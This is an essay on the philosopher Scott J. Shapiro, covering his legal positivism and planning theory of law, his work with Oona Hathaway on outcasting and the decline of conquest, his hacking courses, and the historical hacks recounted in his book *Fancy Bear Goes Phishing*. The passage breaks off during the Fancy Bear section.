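# Scott J. Shapiro: from the philosophy of law to cybersecurity and legal AI

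## Education, academic posts and early work on rules

Scott J. Shapiro is an American philosopher of law who holds the Charles F. Southmayd chair at Yale Law School. He became known for his work on the old question of what law is and how it differs from morality. He wrote two books on law and war, *Legality* (2011) and, with Oona Hathaway, *The Internationalists* (2017), followed by a history of hacking, *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing* (2023). Since about 2022 he has also built software that reasons about legal rules. He had programmed in his youth, and computing fits his work on law because a program is also a set of rules, which a machine follows exactly as written, even where the programmer made a mistake. Shapiro now looks at statutes in much the same way. The premise of his column *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026) is that machines that follow rules more strictly than the people who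 wrote them can find the loopholes before lawyers do.

### Degrees and posts

Shapiro studied philosophy at Columbia, receiving his BA in 1987 according to *Scott Shapiro*, an unsigned directory page on AcademicJobs. He then earned his law degree from Yale Law School in 1990. His publisher, Simon & Schuster, says he was senior editor of *The Yale Law Journal* there.

That July he took the New York bar exam. In *Introducing 'Posting Through the Singularity'* (2026), Shapiro remembers some 7,400 candidates in the freezing halls of a Manhattan convention center, with news vans outside for John F. Kennedy Jr., who had already failed twice. Shapiro had studied fourteen hours a day for six weeks because, by his account, he had learned many things at Yale but not the law. He was also starting graduate school in philosophy and did not want to be the student who had flunked the bar. He left the exam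 fairly sure he had failed. He was confident of his answers to two of the 200 multiple-choice questions, and one of those only asked him to define the difference between contributory negligence, where a victim's own carelessness defeats the claim, and comparative negligence, where it reduces the damages.

He clerked for Judge Pierre Leval at the federal trial court in Manhattan and completed a doctorate at Columbia in 1996. Isaac Levi, a philosopher of rational choice and belief, supervised his thesis, *Rules and Practical Reasoning*.

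Accounts differ on when Shapiro began teaching at the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law, part of Yeshiva University in New York. Some give 1999, while AcademicJobs gives 1996, though on a page that wrongly places him at Stanford. The journal page for Shapiro's *On Hart's Way Out* (1998) lists him at Yeshiva, which fits 1996 better than 1999.

In 2005 he left for the University of Michigan, where he taught in both the law school and the philosophy department. Yale Law School made him an offer in February 2008. In *Yale Makes Offer to Michigan's Shapiro* (2008), on Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter expected the loss to be a big blow to Michigan for students combining a law degree with a philosophy doctorate, and a significant boost for Yale. Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2008) announced his arrival that summer as professor of law and philosophy. He received the Southmayd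 chair in April 2012. Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2012) listed his fields as jurisprudence; international, constitutional, criminal and family law; the philosophy of action; and the theory of authority, and did not mention computers.

Besides holding the law chair, Shapiro is a professor of philosophy and, according to Lawfare's *Scott Shapiro*, director of Yale's Center for Law and Philosophy. He edited *The Oxford Handbook of Jurisprudence and Philosophy of Law* (2002) with Jules Coleman and Kenneth Einar Himma. USENIX's *Scott Shapiro, Yale University* lists him as an editor of the journal *Legal Theory* and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and as founding director of the Yale CyberSecurity Lab. He advised the US government's cybersecurity agency on AI ethics from 2024 to 2025, according to TalksOnLaw's *Professor Scott J. Shapiro*.

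### Valid law and unjust law

Jurisprudence, the philosophy of law, asks what law is and why it binds people. Introductions to the subject usually start with an unjust statute, such as the Fugitive Slave Act, which the United States Congress passed in 1850. The act compelled people in free states to help return those who had escaped from slavery and punished anyone who sheltered them. Although the president signed it and courts enforced it, its injustice raises the question of whether it was law.

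A legal positivist would say that the Fugitive Slave Act was law even though it was wicked. Legal positivism is the view that what the law is ultimately depends on social facts, such as who voted for what and which texts officials treat as binding, and not on what is morally right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that the name probably comes from the idea that law is "posited", or laid down by people, in contrast to a natural law derived from morality. A positivist can still condemn the Act and say that people ought to have broken it.

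This seems to give a judge an easy solution, which is to say that the statute is valid but too unjust to apply. In *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, Dyzenhaus (2022) doubts that it is so easy. If it were, he remarks, every philosopher of law would be a positivist, and seminars would cover natural law only as a historical curiosity. His objection has some merit. If "valid" means only that the right people voted for the statute, we still need to know why a judge, or anybody else, should treat it as a reason to do anything.

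### Hart, Dworkin and the case of the defective car

Modern positivism is largely the work of the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that every legal system rests on a rule of recognition, a convention among judges about which standards count as law. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticized Hart's theory in 1967, and the debate has continued since. According to the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz, Hart's side holds that social facts determine the content of the law, while Dworkin's side holds that moral facts play a part.

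Shapiro's *The "Hart-Dworkin" Debate: A Short Guide for the Perplexed* (2007) gives the clearest account of the debate. Dworkin's opening case was *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, which a New Jersey court decided in 1960. A defect in a car had injured the plaintiff, who had signed a waiver of the manufacturer's liability. No explicit rule allowed the court to ignore the waiver, but it still found for the plaintiff, citing principles that included car makers' special obligation in how they build and sell their cars.

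For Dworkin, rules are all-or-nothing, in that a valid rule settles any case it applies to, while principles have weight and judges must balance them against each other. He argued that judges treat such principles as binding law, and that some bind because they seem fair, whether or not a legislature or court has adopted them. If he is right, a test of law based only on a standard's source (its "pedigree") will miss part of the law.

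Shapiro says Hart never thought that law contained only rules, though generations of students have learned that he did. Hart did believe that judges sometimes have to go beyond the law and use their discretion, but his reason was that general words always leave doubtful cases at the edges, so no statute or precedent can settle every case in advance. On Shapiro's reading, Hart and Dworkin had a deeper disagreement than the one over principles or discretion, which was about what makes a standard part of the law. Hart thought law consists of the standards that people have socially marked out as authoritative, while Dworkin thought that what counts as law also depends partly on morality, so law can continue where social guidance has stopped.

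Hart's followers answered *Henningsen* in two incompatible ways. Joseph Raz and other "exclusive" positivists kept the pedigree test. They said a judge may have a legal duty to apply a moral principle without that principle becoming law, just as a judge who must apply French law to a contract does not turn it into American law. "Inclusive" positivists such as Jules Coleman said that morality can be a test of law if judges have a convention of using it as one. Dworkin objected that judges disagree about morality, and a convention needs agreement. Coleman answered that judges can agree on the test and still disagree about its results. Hart sided with the inclusive positivists in a postscript published after his death.

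Shapiro concludes in the guide that the positivists successfully answered this attack. *Ronald Dworkin*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the volume that contains the guide, finds him convincing on that point. Shapiro had taken a side nine years earlier on the separate question of which of the two replies is right.

### How a rule can give a new reason

In his doctoral thesis and early papers, Shapiro asked how a rule can give someone a reason to act that they did not already have. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for pedestrians at a crossing. If a driver already has good reason to stop, the rule looks redundant. If the driver has better reason to keep going, it is hard to see how the rule could change that. Yet people follow rules and often think it reasonable to do so.

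As Shapiro reads him, Hart answers that rules supply a special kind of reason. These reasons are "content-independent", meaning that the fact that a rule requires an act is itself a reason to do it, whatever the act's merits. They are also "peremptory", meaning that they are supposed to cut off the person's own weighing of pros and cons. A driver who stops because the law requires it is following the rule, while one who stops only out of concern for the pedestrian does what the rule requires without being guided by it.

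*On Hart's Way Out* applies this idea to the foundations of law. Hart had to escape a regress. On the usual account, Parliament's right to make law comes from custom, so some legal norm must make custom binding. That norm cannot come from Parliament, which would be circular. It cannot come from custom either, because if custom were enough to make the norm binding, the norm would be unnecessary. If it comes from the judges, the source of their authority must be explained in turn. Hart ended the regress with a practice. The rule of recognition exists because officials follow it, and it needs no further rule behind it.

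Shapiro argued that this escape is incompatible with inclusive positivism if legal rules are also meant to guide conduct. A rule of recognition might require a judge to do what morality requires when the statutes give no answer. In a case like *Henningsen*, the judge works out that fairness puts a special burden on car makers, and rules for the plaintiff. If the principle about car makers is itself a law because it is morally correct, its legal status adds nothing, since the judge was already going to do what morality requires. The judge also cannot learn anything from the principle, because the judge must work out that morality demands it before recognising it as law. The principle therefore makes no practical difference, and for Shapiro a standard that cannot make one is not a legal rule.

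Ordinary legislation passes this test. A legislature that set a speed limit of 65 miles an hour could have chosen 55, or none, and a judge committed to applying whatever the legislature enacts needs the statute in order to know what to do. Even a statute against murder passes, although it repeats what morality already says, because the legislature might not have enacted it. Moral rules do not come and go like that. (Shapiro allowed in a footnote that this is slightly too strong, since new kinds of behaviour can bring new moral rules with them.)

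A master's thesis by Phillips (2011), *Rescuing Hart and Inclusive Legal Positivism from the Charge of Inconsistency*, sets out the argument as three claims that cannot all be true: morality can be a test of law, every legal system rests on a convention among its judges, and legal rules must make a practical difference. Shapiro gives up the first and joins the exclusive positivists. Most of his critics, including Coleman, Himma, Matthew Kramer and Wilfrid Waluchow, prefer to weaken the third so that only some legal rules need to make a difference, while Shapiro insists that every rule must be capable of making one.

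Phillips grants him this point but thinks he has misread Hart on content-independent reasons. Hart explained the idea in terms of intention. Someone who gives a command intends their expression of intention to be taken as a reason. If that is all the idea amounts to, a moral rule could also serve as a reason of this kind, and so guide people as law.

The critics' main reply seems to me-->

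## "Legality" and "The Internationalists": what law is and how it works without police

In his early papers, Shapiro accepted Hart's view that legal authority ultimately rests on a practice among officials. By the time he wrote *Legality*, he thought this view was incomplete, and he spends much of the book trying to complete it.

### The first lawmaker

A village council that claims to make its village's first law needs a rule that gives it the power to do so, and whoever made that rule needed legal power too. In "Legality", Shapiro calls this regress the Possibility Puzzle. A discussion of the book in the online magazine Berfrois treats it as a chicken-and-egg problem.

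A natural law theorist can stop the regress by saying that the council has authority because people morally ought to obey it. But that makes it hard to explain how a wicked government could have legal authority, as positivists think some plainly do. Shapiro objects to Hart's view on the grounds that a practice is only something people do, while a rule concerns what they ought to do. Everyone in an office might eat lunch at noon without anyone being required to.

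*The Ineliminability of Hartian Social Rules* defends Hart by arguing that Shapiro uses his key terms in shifting senses, and that the puzzle doesn't threaten Hart once their meanings are fixed. This seems at least partly right. Hart never based law on habit alone, since his account also requires officials to treat the practice as a standard and to criticize colleagues who depart from it. Still, one can ask why the officials' attitude should put anyone under a requirement, and Shapiro has something to add on that question.

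Shapiro takes his account of planning from Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action. For Bratman, to intend something is to have a plan, usually a partial one. Someone who plans to fly to Boston on Friday has to work out how to reach the airport, can't sensibly also plan to be in Chicago that afternoon, and shouldn't reconsider the trip on Thursday without a good reason. Without this discipline, planning would be useless to people with limited time and foresight. These are requirements of rationality, not morality, so they apply equally to a burglar planning a break-in.

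Shapiro avoids the regress by arguing that people don't need authorization to make plans. The founders of a legal system adopt a plan about who will make rules and who will apply them. If the officials accept the plan and mostly carry it out, the council has its power. According to a review of the book in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, people can create law because they can create plans.

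### From a dinner to a legal system

*Legality* builds up to law from a simple example in which two friends decide to cook dinner together. They have to agree on a dish, divide the work, and be able to rely on each other to do it. The friends then start a cooking club. With more members, discussing every menu becomes tiresome, so the club adopts general policies and lets some members decide for the rest. These members now plan for the others, under a plan that everyone shares. According to Jotwell, the moral is that more complicated goals need more sophisticated plans.

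Shapiro then moves the cooks to an island, where they have to divide up land and settle disputes among people who may not like or know each other. Bratman had mainly studied small groups whose members are committed to a joint activity. Shapiro requires less commitment, because a clerk who cares nothing for the government's goals can still carry out a share of its plan. Plans also let a group allow for its members' weaknesses. It can decide in advance what it does not trust people to decide later, and leave the rest open until it knows more.

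Shapiro adds conditions that distinguish a legal system from other groups that plan, such as a cooking club or a criminal gang. Legal planning is compulsory for the people under it, and it is "self-certifying", which means roughly that the organization can enforce its rules without first proving to some superior that they are valid. It must also have a moral aim. In a sentence that Berfrois quotes, the law's master plan aims "to solve those moral problems that cannot be solved, or solved as well," by other means, such as custom, persuasion or promises. The solutions to these problems are complex, contentious or arbitrary. Which side of the road to drive on is arbitrary, while how much tax each person owes is both complex and contentious. A large society can't debate either question anew each time it comes up.

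This last condition looks strange in a positivist book. Shapiro answers that a legal system must aim to solve moral problems but need not succeed. The Fugitive Slave Act can count as law because the government that passed it presented itself as solving such problems, even though the Act made a terrible one worse.

### Why a plan cannot reopen its own questions

This gives Shapiro a new argument for exclusive positivism. People make plans to settle questions so that they need not deliberate about them again. Suppose the two friends cannot agree on what to cook, and one of them proposes a plan to cook whatever is best. To find out what this plan requires, they would have to restart the argument it was supposed to end. Shapiro concludes that a plan's requirements cannot depend on the answers to the questions it exists to settle. Laws are plans, or norms that work like plans, and they exist to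 settle moral questions, so what the law requires cannot depend on moral facts.

The tax case shows the appeal of this. If a tax statute were binding only where it set a fair rate, every taxpayer would have to work out the fair rate before knowing what to pay, and passing the statute would have been pointless. The argument resembles Shapiro's 1998 claim that a legal rule must be able to make a practical difference, but it has a better foundation because he can now explain why anyone would want such rules.

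The argument is weakest where it moves from "some questions" to "all moral questions". A constitution that bans cruel punishments makes cruelty the test but leaves open which punishments are cruel, so a judge who considers whether a punishment is cruel is not reopening a question the drafters settled. Shapiro can reply that the plan is unfinished there and that the judge goes outside the law to finish it. This reply is consistent, but the judge does the same thing on either description, so it is hard to see what the disagreement is about beyond how to use the word "law".

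The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy holds in *Inclusive Non-Positivism* (2015) that law has an ideal side as well as an authoritative one, and that extreme injustice is not law. The title of his 2016 article in the journal *Jurisprudence* places Shapiro "between Positivism and Non-Positivism". The description is understandable, because Shapiro gives law a necessary moral aim, which is about half of what Alexy wants. Alexy's test also interferes little with planning, because a judge who strikes down only monstrous statutes leaves nearly every settled question settled. A positivist would have to reply that people disagree about which statutes are monstrous too, as Americans did in 1850.

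In a more awkward version of this complaint, *Planning Positivism and Planning Natural Law* argues that a natural lawyer could accept the main claims of *Legality*. The natural lawyer would agree that laws are shared plans with a moral aim, and add that a plan which betrays the aim is a defective case of law. Shapiro's only defence against this position is his argument about settled questions.

Other critics doubt that laws are plans at all. Nobody planned most custom, and judges built up the common law case by case. Shapiro covers these with his category of "plan-like norms", which a master plan requires officials to apply. Ehrenberg, in *Law as Plan and Artifact*, finds much to like in treating law as a human tool, but thinks the idea of an institution explains more than the idea of a plan. Jeremy Waldron's review, *Planning for Legality* (2011), opens by recalling that John Austin likened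 laws to commands and Oliver Wendell Holmes likened them to predictions of what courts will do. In an extract reprinted by the bookseller World of Books, Waldron says that planning can illuminate law "without necessarily blinding us to other analogies". This praises planning as an analogy, but Shapiro had made the stronger claim to say what law is.

Another question is whom the law binds, since the demands of rational planning apply to people who have adopted the plan. A contributor to *The Planning Theory of Law*, a 2013 critical collection edited by Damiano Canale and Giovanni Tuzet, asks whether Shapiro means that everyone subject to the law has adopted it. If so, the theory is false of many people. If only officials have adopted it, their consistency gives a reluctant taxpayer no reason to pay. Celano, in *Law, Plans and Practical Rationality*, likewise finds that the theory leaves basic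 questions about reasons for action open. Shapiro partly accepts this in *Legality*. He holds that a statement of legal obligation describes how things stand from the law's point of view, and that whether the person really ought to obey is a separate, moral question. This position is sensible, but it means the planning theory explains much less about why law binds people than about how officials can run a legal system.

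Shapiro also applied the theory to a problem he had left unsolved in his guide to the Hart-Dworkin debate. Dworkin pointed out in the 1980s that judges disagree about how to read statutes, with some going by the text and others by the purpose. This is odd if law rests on agreement among officials. Shapiro answers that the right method depends on how far the system's designers trusted the people who would apply it. Designers who distrust judges want them to stay close to the text. How much the designers trusted judges is a historical fact, so positivism survives the objection, although judges may find it as hard to agree on the history as on the statute.

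Even so, reviewers rated the book highly. *Legality, Morality, Duality* (2014) quotes Frederick Schauer, who credited Shapiro with a novel and valuable account of why law exists and what allows it to flourish.

### Enforcement by exclusion

Shapiro's definition of law does not require police or prisons. This matters for international law, which many people refuse to call law because no world police force enforces it. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) accept for the sake of argument that law needs enforcement, but they reject the assumptions that a legal system must enforce its rules through its own officials and that it must use physical force.

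Modern states do work this way. A rule against parking by a fire hydrant leads to a ticket, and if the driver ignores the ticket, the city eventually tows the car. But medieval Iceland had courts and no police. A court could declare a man an outlaw, and it was then up to other Icelanders to shun him or drive him out. The medieval church excommunicated people. Hathaway and Shapiro's word for enforcement by shutting a rule-breaker out of the benefits of cooperation is "outcasting". (Iceland is an imperfect example, since anyone could kill a full outlaw.)

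States now enforce much of international law on each other in this way. If a member of the World Trade Organization breaks the trade rules and will not stop, the organization can authorize the injured member to raise its own tariffs in return. These tariffs must be proportionate, which makes sense because governments often want an excuse for tariffs. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, works differently. If one country releases banned chemicals, releasing more in response would defeat the purpose, so other countries restrict trade in the chemicals instead. Hathaway and Shapiro compare eight such regimes and argue that they differ in ways that suit the problems they have to solve.

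They also note that outcasting works only on states that want the benefits, favours the powerful over the weak, and cannot physically stop an army. In *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro’s Outcasting* (Opinio Juris, 2011), a contributor to a symposium on the article worried that the theory takes sovereign states for granted as the foundation of international law. That description is fair, but it does not show that outcasting fails where states are the main actors.

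### The end of the right of conquest

In *The Internationalists*, Hathaway and Shapiro turn from how international law works to whether it has ever changed anything important. Their test case is the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Sixty-three nations joined it, and just over a decade later all of them except Ireland were at war. Historians have mostly treated the pact as a joke.

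Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the Pact reversed the legal rules of the old order. Before it, war was a lawful way for a state to enforce its rights, much as a lawsuit is for a person. No court stood above states to judge their claims, so the winner could legally keep what it conquered. Unpaid debts were a main legal justification for the United States' war with Mexico in 1846, from which it gained 525,000 square miles (Hathaway and Shapiro, *Might Unmakes Right*, 2025). Treaties signed under threat of force were valid. Neutral states had to treat both sides alike, so they could not legally impose economic sanctions on an aggressor.

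Once war was unlawful, these rules no longer made sense. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, refused to recognize its gains, and members of the League of Nations did the same. In 1941, the American attorney general relied on the Pact to defend sending arms to Germany's enemies. At Nuremberg, prosecutors charged Nazi leaders with planning aggressive war in violation of the Pact. The United Nations Charter restated the ban in 1945 and widened it to cover threats and uses of force. This left a question about cyberattacks that later drew Shapiro to the subject of hacking. Sanctions, now legal, took over some of the functions of war. Outcasting therefore explains how a ban on force could be enforced.

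### Counting conquests

To support their historical claim, Hathaway and Shapiro went through all known cases since 1816 in which a state acquired territory during a military conflict, with the help of 18 Yale law students. They started from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic database, and summarized the results in an article for *The New York Times*, which Gulf News republished as *Outlawing war, it actually worked*.

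| | 1816–1928 | 1948–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conquests | about one every 10 months | 0.26 a year, or about one every 4 years |
| Territory taken per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |
| Average state's chance of suffering a conquest in a given year | 1.33% | 0.17% |

At the earlier rate a state could expect to lose territory about once in 75 years, and at the later rate about once in 600. States made many conquests between 1929 and 1948, but the victors of the Second World War reversed almost all of them. Hathaway and Shapiro emphasize that the cutoff for these reversals was 1928 rather than 1939, so the Allies also undid the seizures of Manchuria and Ethiopia. The Soviet Union was the large exception, since Stalin kept several gains.

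The decline is real, but comparing the periods before and after 1928 can't show what caused it. The Second World War, nuclear weapons, the United Nations, American dominance and the end of the European empires all came after 1928 too. The comparison also depends on where the first column ends. Mulder, in *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, points out that conquest had been falling since the 1890s and had nearly stopped by March 1921. Between then and April 1928 he finds only two seizures by force, compared with about eight expected at the old rate. They were an American annexation of a Pacific reef and Lithuania's occupation of the Klaipėda region. Together they came to some 1,100 square miles, or under 160 a year, far less than the yearly average after 1948.

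Mulder's finding also weakens the argument from the reversals. If states conquered almost nothing between 1921 and 1928, restoring the borders of 1928 would look nearly the same as restoring those of 1921, and the dividing line could as easily mark the League of Nations as the Pact. According to The Weaker Party (2022), a blog that reposted a *Vox* article on the subject, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal gives some of the credit to the League's Covenant and to American enforcement after 1945. Brazeal, in *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict*, goes back further, to a Hague convention of 1907 that restricted the use of war to collect debts, the sort of claim the United States had made against Mexico.

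The historian Isabel Hull, reviewing *The Internationalists* in the *London Review of Books* in 2018, objected that international law already restrained war in the nineteenth century more than the book's "might makes right" account of the old order suggests. Her earlier book, *A Scrap of Paper* (2014), is about how seriously governments took that law in the First World War, which Britain entered after Germany broke a treaty protecting Belgium's neutrality. If Hull is right, the law changed gradually, and 1928 was one of several steps.

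Hathaway and Shapiro accept that nuclear weapons and trade both mattered but call them incomplete explanations. They argue that nuclear states use their weapons to deter attacks, not to seize land, and that states find trade more profitable than conquest because conquests no longer "stick". Both explanations, they say, presuppose that might no longer makes right. The point about trade is a good one, but Mulder counters that world trade boomed while conquest was legal, and that conquest returned when trade collapsed in the 1930s. The point about nuclear weapons seems weaker to me, since a government might avoid nuclear conquest simply because it does not want to rule ruined land or start a larger war.

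Some critics dispute the measurements too. In comments reported by Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Dan Altman noted that the database leaves out failed attempts to take territory, so it cannot show whether states have stopped trying. A reviewer for Lawfare objected to the book's wider claims about peace, arguing that a count of wars ignores how many people each one kills. History News Network published a blunt reply arguing that the conquests after 1928 were undone only because the most terrible war in history forced this.

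The counts show that conquest became rare, but they are weak evidence that the Pact was the cause. Hathaway and Shapiro have better evidence in the fact that officials such as Stimson used the Pact to justify actions that the old law forbade. This shows that the Pact supplied the legal reasons for the new order, which is a weaker claim than that the Pact caused it.

### The ban on force since 2025

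The data stop before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Hathaway and Shapiro have since become much less confident that the ban will last. In their *Foreign Affairs* article *Might Unmakes Right*, they argue that President Trump's threats to take Greenland and the Panama Canal, and his pressure on Ukraine to give up land, amount to an attack on the ban itself. Earlier American governments had broken the rules, notably in Iraq in 2003, but still claimed to be following them. Hathaway and Shapiro also think Trump is damaging outcasting. Sanctions work best when states use them rarely and against clear violations, and tariffs imposed on a whim make it harder to recognize an economic penalty as punishment for breaking the law.

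Hathaway has also written on the subject without Shapiro, including in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* (Hathaway and Patrick, 2025). After the United States bombed Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, Hathaway argued that drug trafficking is not an "armed attack" and so cannot justify self-defence, in an essay reposted by The Greek Courier (2026).

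A week later she and Shapiro returned to *Foreign Affairs* together. As China Daily's *Yale professors* (2026) quotes the article, what troubled them most was that the administration offered "no real argument" for what it had done. A system of rules can survive some hypocrisy, they wrote, but "nihilism will bring it down". (China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons to like the article.)

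This worry fits the planning theory well, since a shared plan depends on people continuing to treat it as settled, but it fits the argument of *The Internationalists* less well. Hathaway and Shapiro now say that the ban shaped behaviour largely because states expected the United States to respond to violations, as it did when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. This is a large concession to those who credited American power all along. They hope other countries will take over enforcement, and note that 142 joined the United States in 2022 in condemning Russia's attempted annexation of Ukrainian territory. But shutting the United States out of the world economy would be much harder than shutting out Russia.

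## Learning to hack, teaching it, and "Fancy Bear Goes Phishing"

When *The Internationalists* came out in 2017, readers asked Shapiro what its history of war meant for cyberwar. He didn't know, and trying to find out took him back to computers after almost thirty years away. He was new to hacking, though, and was 52 when he first hacked a computer.

### Ten years of programming

In *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, Shapiro traces his interest in computers to a ninth-grade biology classroom that had a TRS-80, an early personal computer. A classmate was using it to calculate the times of Friday sunsets, when the Jewish Sabbath begins. Shapiro's father, who worked at Bell Labs, was already bringing home microchips for him to wire into simple calculating machines, and his parents later bought him an Apple II. He kept his programs on cassette tapes, which loaded about one time in three. At Columbia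 in the 1980s he coded in Pascal and Fortran, and he started a database company, Scott Shapiro Consultants, whose clients included an investment bank and Time-Life Books. According to *Best New (Cyber) Read*, an interview on the website of the security company Tanium, he coded for ten years and published in the journal *Theoretical Computer Science*.

Shapiro says he was a computer science major, but the biography in *Hacking and Cybersecurity* (O'Brien, Shapiro and Wittes, 2023) lists his degree as philosophy. He could have taken two majors or switched. His accounts of when he stopped coding also differ slightly. He told the interviewer quoted by Marshall, in *Author Scott J. Shapiro explains the role of ‘upcode’ in famous hacks*, that he gave it up in the middle of law school, but in the book he closes the company in the early 1990s, after starting his doctorate.

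He expected to catch up quickly but didn't recognize the names of the main programming languages. He relearned C and assembly code, learned the Linux operating system, and audited a graduate course at Yale in which he built a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. He went to hacker conventions and training camps for system administrators. He also hacked the Yale Law School website, which displeased his dean. He told Tanium that he had trouble partly because he looked for instruction in books and dissertations, while people learn to hack from YouTube and online forums.

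### A hacking class for lawyers

His first attempt to teach the subject failed. With Hathaway and the Yale cryptographer Joan Feigenbaum, he won a grant from the Hewlett Foundation for a course on the law and technology of cyber conflict, half of it for law students and half for computer scientists. He told David Schneider of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was the worst class he had ever taught, with half the students bored and the other half confused at any moment.

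He then separated the subjects and, from about 2019, taught law students just hacking. They learned how the internet and encryption work, and by the end of the semester they were cracking passwords, cloning websites and crashing servers. He also founded the Yale CyberSecurity Lab. His biographies give no founding date, but he was already its founding director when he spoke at a 2021 conference of the computing association USENIX. His conference biography describes the lab as providing teaching facilities and mentions no research, so courses are a better place to look for its output than papers.

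In autumn 2022, Shapiro began teaching hacking outside Yale with Sean O'Brien, who leads the Yale Privacy Lab. *A Lawfare Hacking and Cybersecurity Course* (O'Brien, Shapiro and Wittes, 2022) announced live classes on Tuesday evenings for supporters of Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Students would practise on virtual machines, simulated computers that they could attack without harming anyone. They needed no programming or mathematics, according to *Can You Hack It?* (O'Brien, 2022). Lawfare began releasing the recordings to the public on May 23, 2023, the day Shapiro's book came out.

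In AccessCyber's *Meet the Law Professor Teaching Future Lawyers How to Hack*, Shapiro says lawyers should learn to hack because he and his students could hardly "talk intelligently about regulating an activity that we can't even imagine." In an essay for *The New York Times*, which Khaleej Times reprinted, he adds that he wants students who may go on to work in government or for technology companies to see how little technology alone can do.

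Scott Greenfield, a criminal defence lawyer, objected to the class in a *Tuesday Talk* post on his blog, Simple Justice. He wrote that some Yale law students think their cause is more righteous than the law and might use hacking to bring down people they disagree with. A software engineer replied in the comments that the class sounded like any introductory security course and would not equip students to do much harm outside the classroom. Another reader thought that students who could not be trusted with basic hacking should not be learning law either, since they could do more damage with it.

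I find these replies persuasive, especially since anyone can learn the same skills online. Other commenters raised a stronger objection, that the class takes time away from learning law. The class's value then depends on whether lawyers who have cracked a password write better rules than lawyers who have only read about it. That is plausible, but Shapiro supports it with his teaching experience, not with a comparison of the two groups.

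### The Morris worm

*Fancy Bear Goes Phishing* is an argument against treating cybersecurity as an engineering problem. Shapiro calls the computer code beneath a user's fingertips "downcode". "Upcode" is his word for everything above them that shapes what people do, including laws, company policies, social norms and habits of mind. His main claim is that upcode shapes downcode, because people write software and respond to the rules and incentives around them. (He also has a third term, "metacode", for the principles of computation itself.)

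His first example is the worm that Robert Morris Jr., a graduate student at Cornell, released at about 8 p.m. on November 2, 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another across a network, and Morris wanted to see how many machines his could reach. Within hours it had disabled computers at universities and laboratories across the country. At the University of Utah, the load on the network, normally between 0.5 and 2, reached 37.

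The worm had four ways of getting into machines that ran the operating system UNIX. One used a feature that let a computer admit users from other "trusted" machines without a password. Another used Finger, a kind of telephone directory for the network. The worm sent Finger a request too long for the space set aside for it. Part of the request overwrote data the computer was using to run the program, and the computer ran that part as instructions. The worm also checked whether a machine already had a copy, but in case administrators faked the answer, Morris had it install another copy one time in seven anyway. He had mistakenly set this rate far too high, and the duplicates overwhelmed the machines.

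After covering the downcode, Shapiro asks why UNIX had such holes. Its creators at Bell Labs, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, built it for researchers who wanted to share resources, and Ritchie admitted in 1979 that they had not designed it with security in mind. Users wanted convenience, and scientific culture favoured openness. In *Scott Shapiro on the Technology and Philosophy of Hacking*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Shapiro recalls that Morris released the worm through an MIT account that had no password. Shapiro defines hacking as defeating a security control, so by his definition Morris did not hack that machine.

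The film *WarGames* (1983) helped bring about federal law on computer crime. In it, a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan saw the film and asked his top general whether this could really happen. A week later, the general reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Congress showed clips at its hearings, passed the first federal law on computer crime in 1984, and in 1986 made it a crime to enter a government computer without authorization and cause more than $1,000 of damage.

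Morris became the first person convicted under the 1986 act. He argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause damage, but the court held that they only had to prove he meant to get in without authorization. He could have gone to prison. The judge instead gave him a $10,000 fine and 400 hours of community service, according to Stuart Jeffries in Prospect's *The age of the hack* (2023), and he is now a professor at MIT. (His father was chief scientist of the National Security Agency's computer security center at the time, which made for a difficult phone call.)

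The case supports Shapiro well, but he gets some of the background wrong. He presents UNIX as a reaction to Multics, an earlier system he describes as bloated and easy to hack. Lippard (2026), who helped develop Multics in the 1980s, points out in *Book Review* that Bell Labs left the project three years before the air force began the security test that Shapiro cites. The developers then fixed the flaws, and in 1985 Multics became the first operating system to earn the government's demanding B2 security rating. UNIX still won, partly because Honeywell, which sold Multics, invested more in another product. This history would have supported Shapiro's argument better, since a safer system existed and lost partly for commercial reasons.

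### From Bulgaria to Mirai

The second case is about viruses. As Shapiro uses the term, a virus needs a user to run it, unlike a worm. In the early 1990s many of the best viruses came from Bulgaria. The most skilled writer there, known only as Dark Avenger, built an engine that scrambled a virus's code each time it copied itself. Antivirus programs looked for known pieces of code, so they could no longer recognize the virus. The researcher Sarah Gordon knows who Dark Avenger is but won't tell Shapiro. Shapiro gives an economic explanation for why so many good viruses came from Bulgaria. The country had been the Eastern Bloc's computer centre and had trained many young engineers who now had nothing to do.

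In 2005, photos from Paris Hilton's phone appeared online. Her phone didn't have Bluetooth, which journalists suspected the hacker had used, but the photos were also on the phone company's servers. Cameron LaCroix, a 16-year-old, phoned a T-Mobile office, claimed to be from headquarters, and got a password from the manager. He then exploited a website that didn't properly check who was visiting it. Shapiro spent about three years tracking LaCroix down and learned the story two weeks before the book went to press. The reporting is good, although it seems to rest largely on LaCroix's word, and Shapiro himself warned Carroll that hackers lie.

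Fancy Bear, the hackers of the book's title, are a unit of Russian military intelligence that broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2016. They also got into the personal email of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. He had received a fake security warning, which a technician described as "legitimate". The technician later said he had meant to type the opposite.

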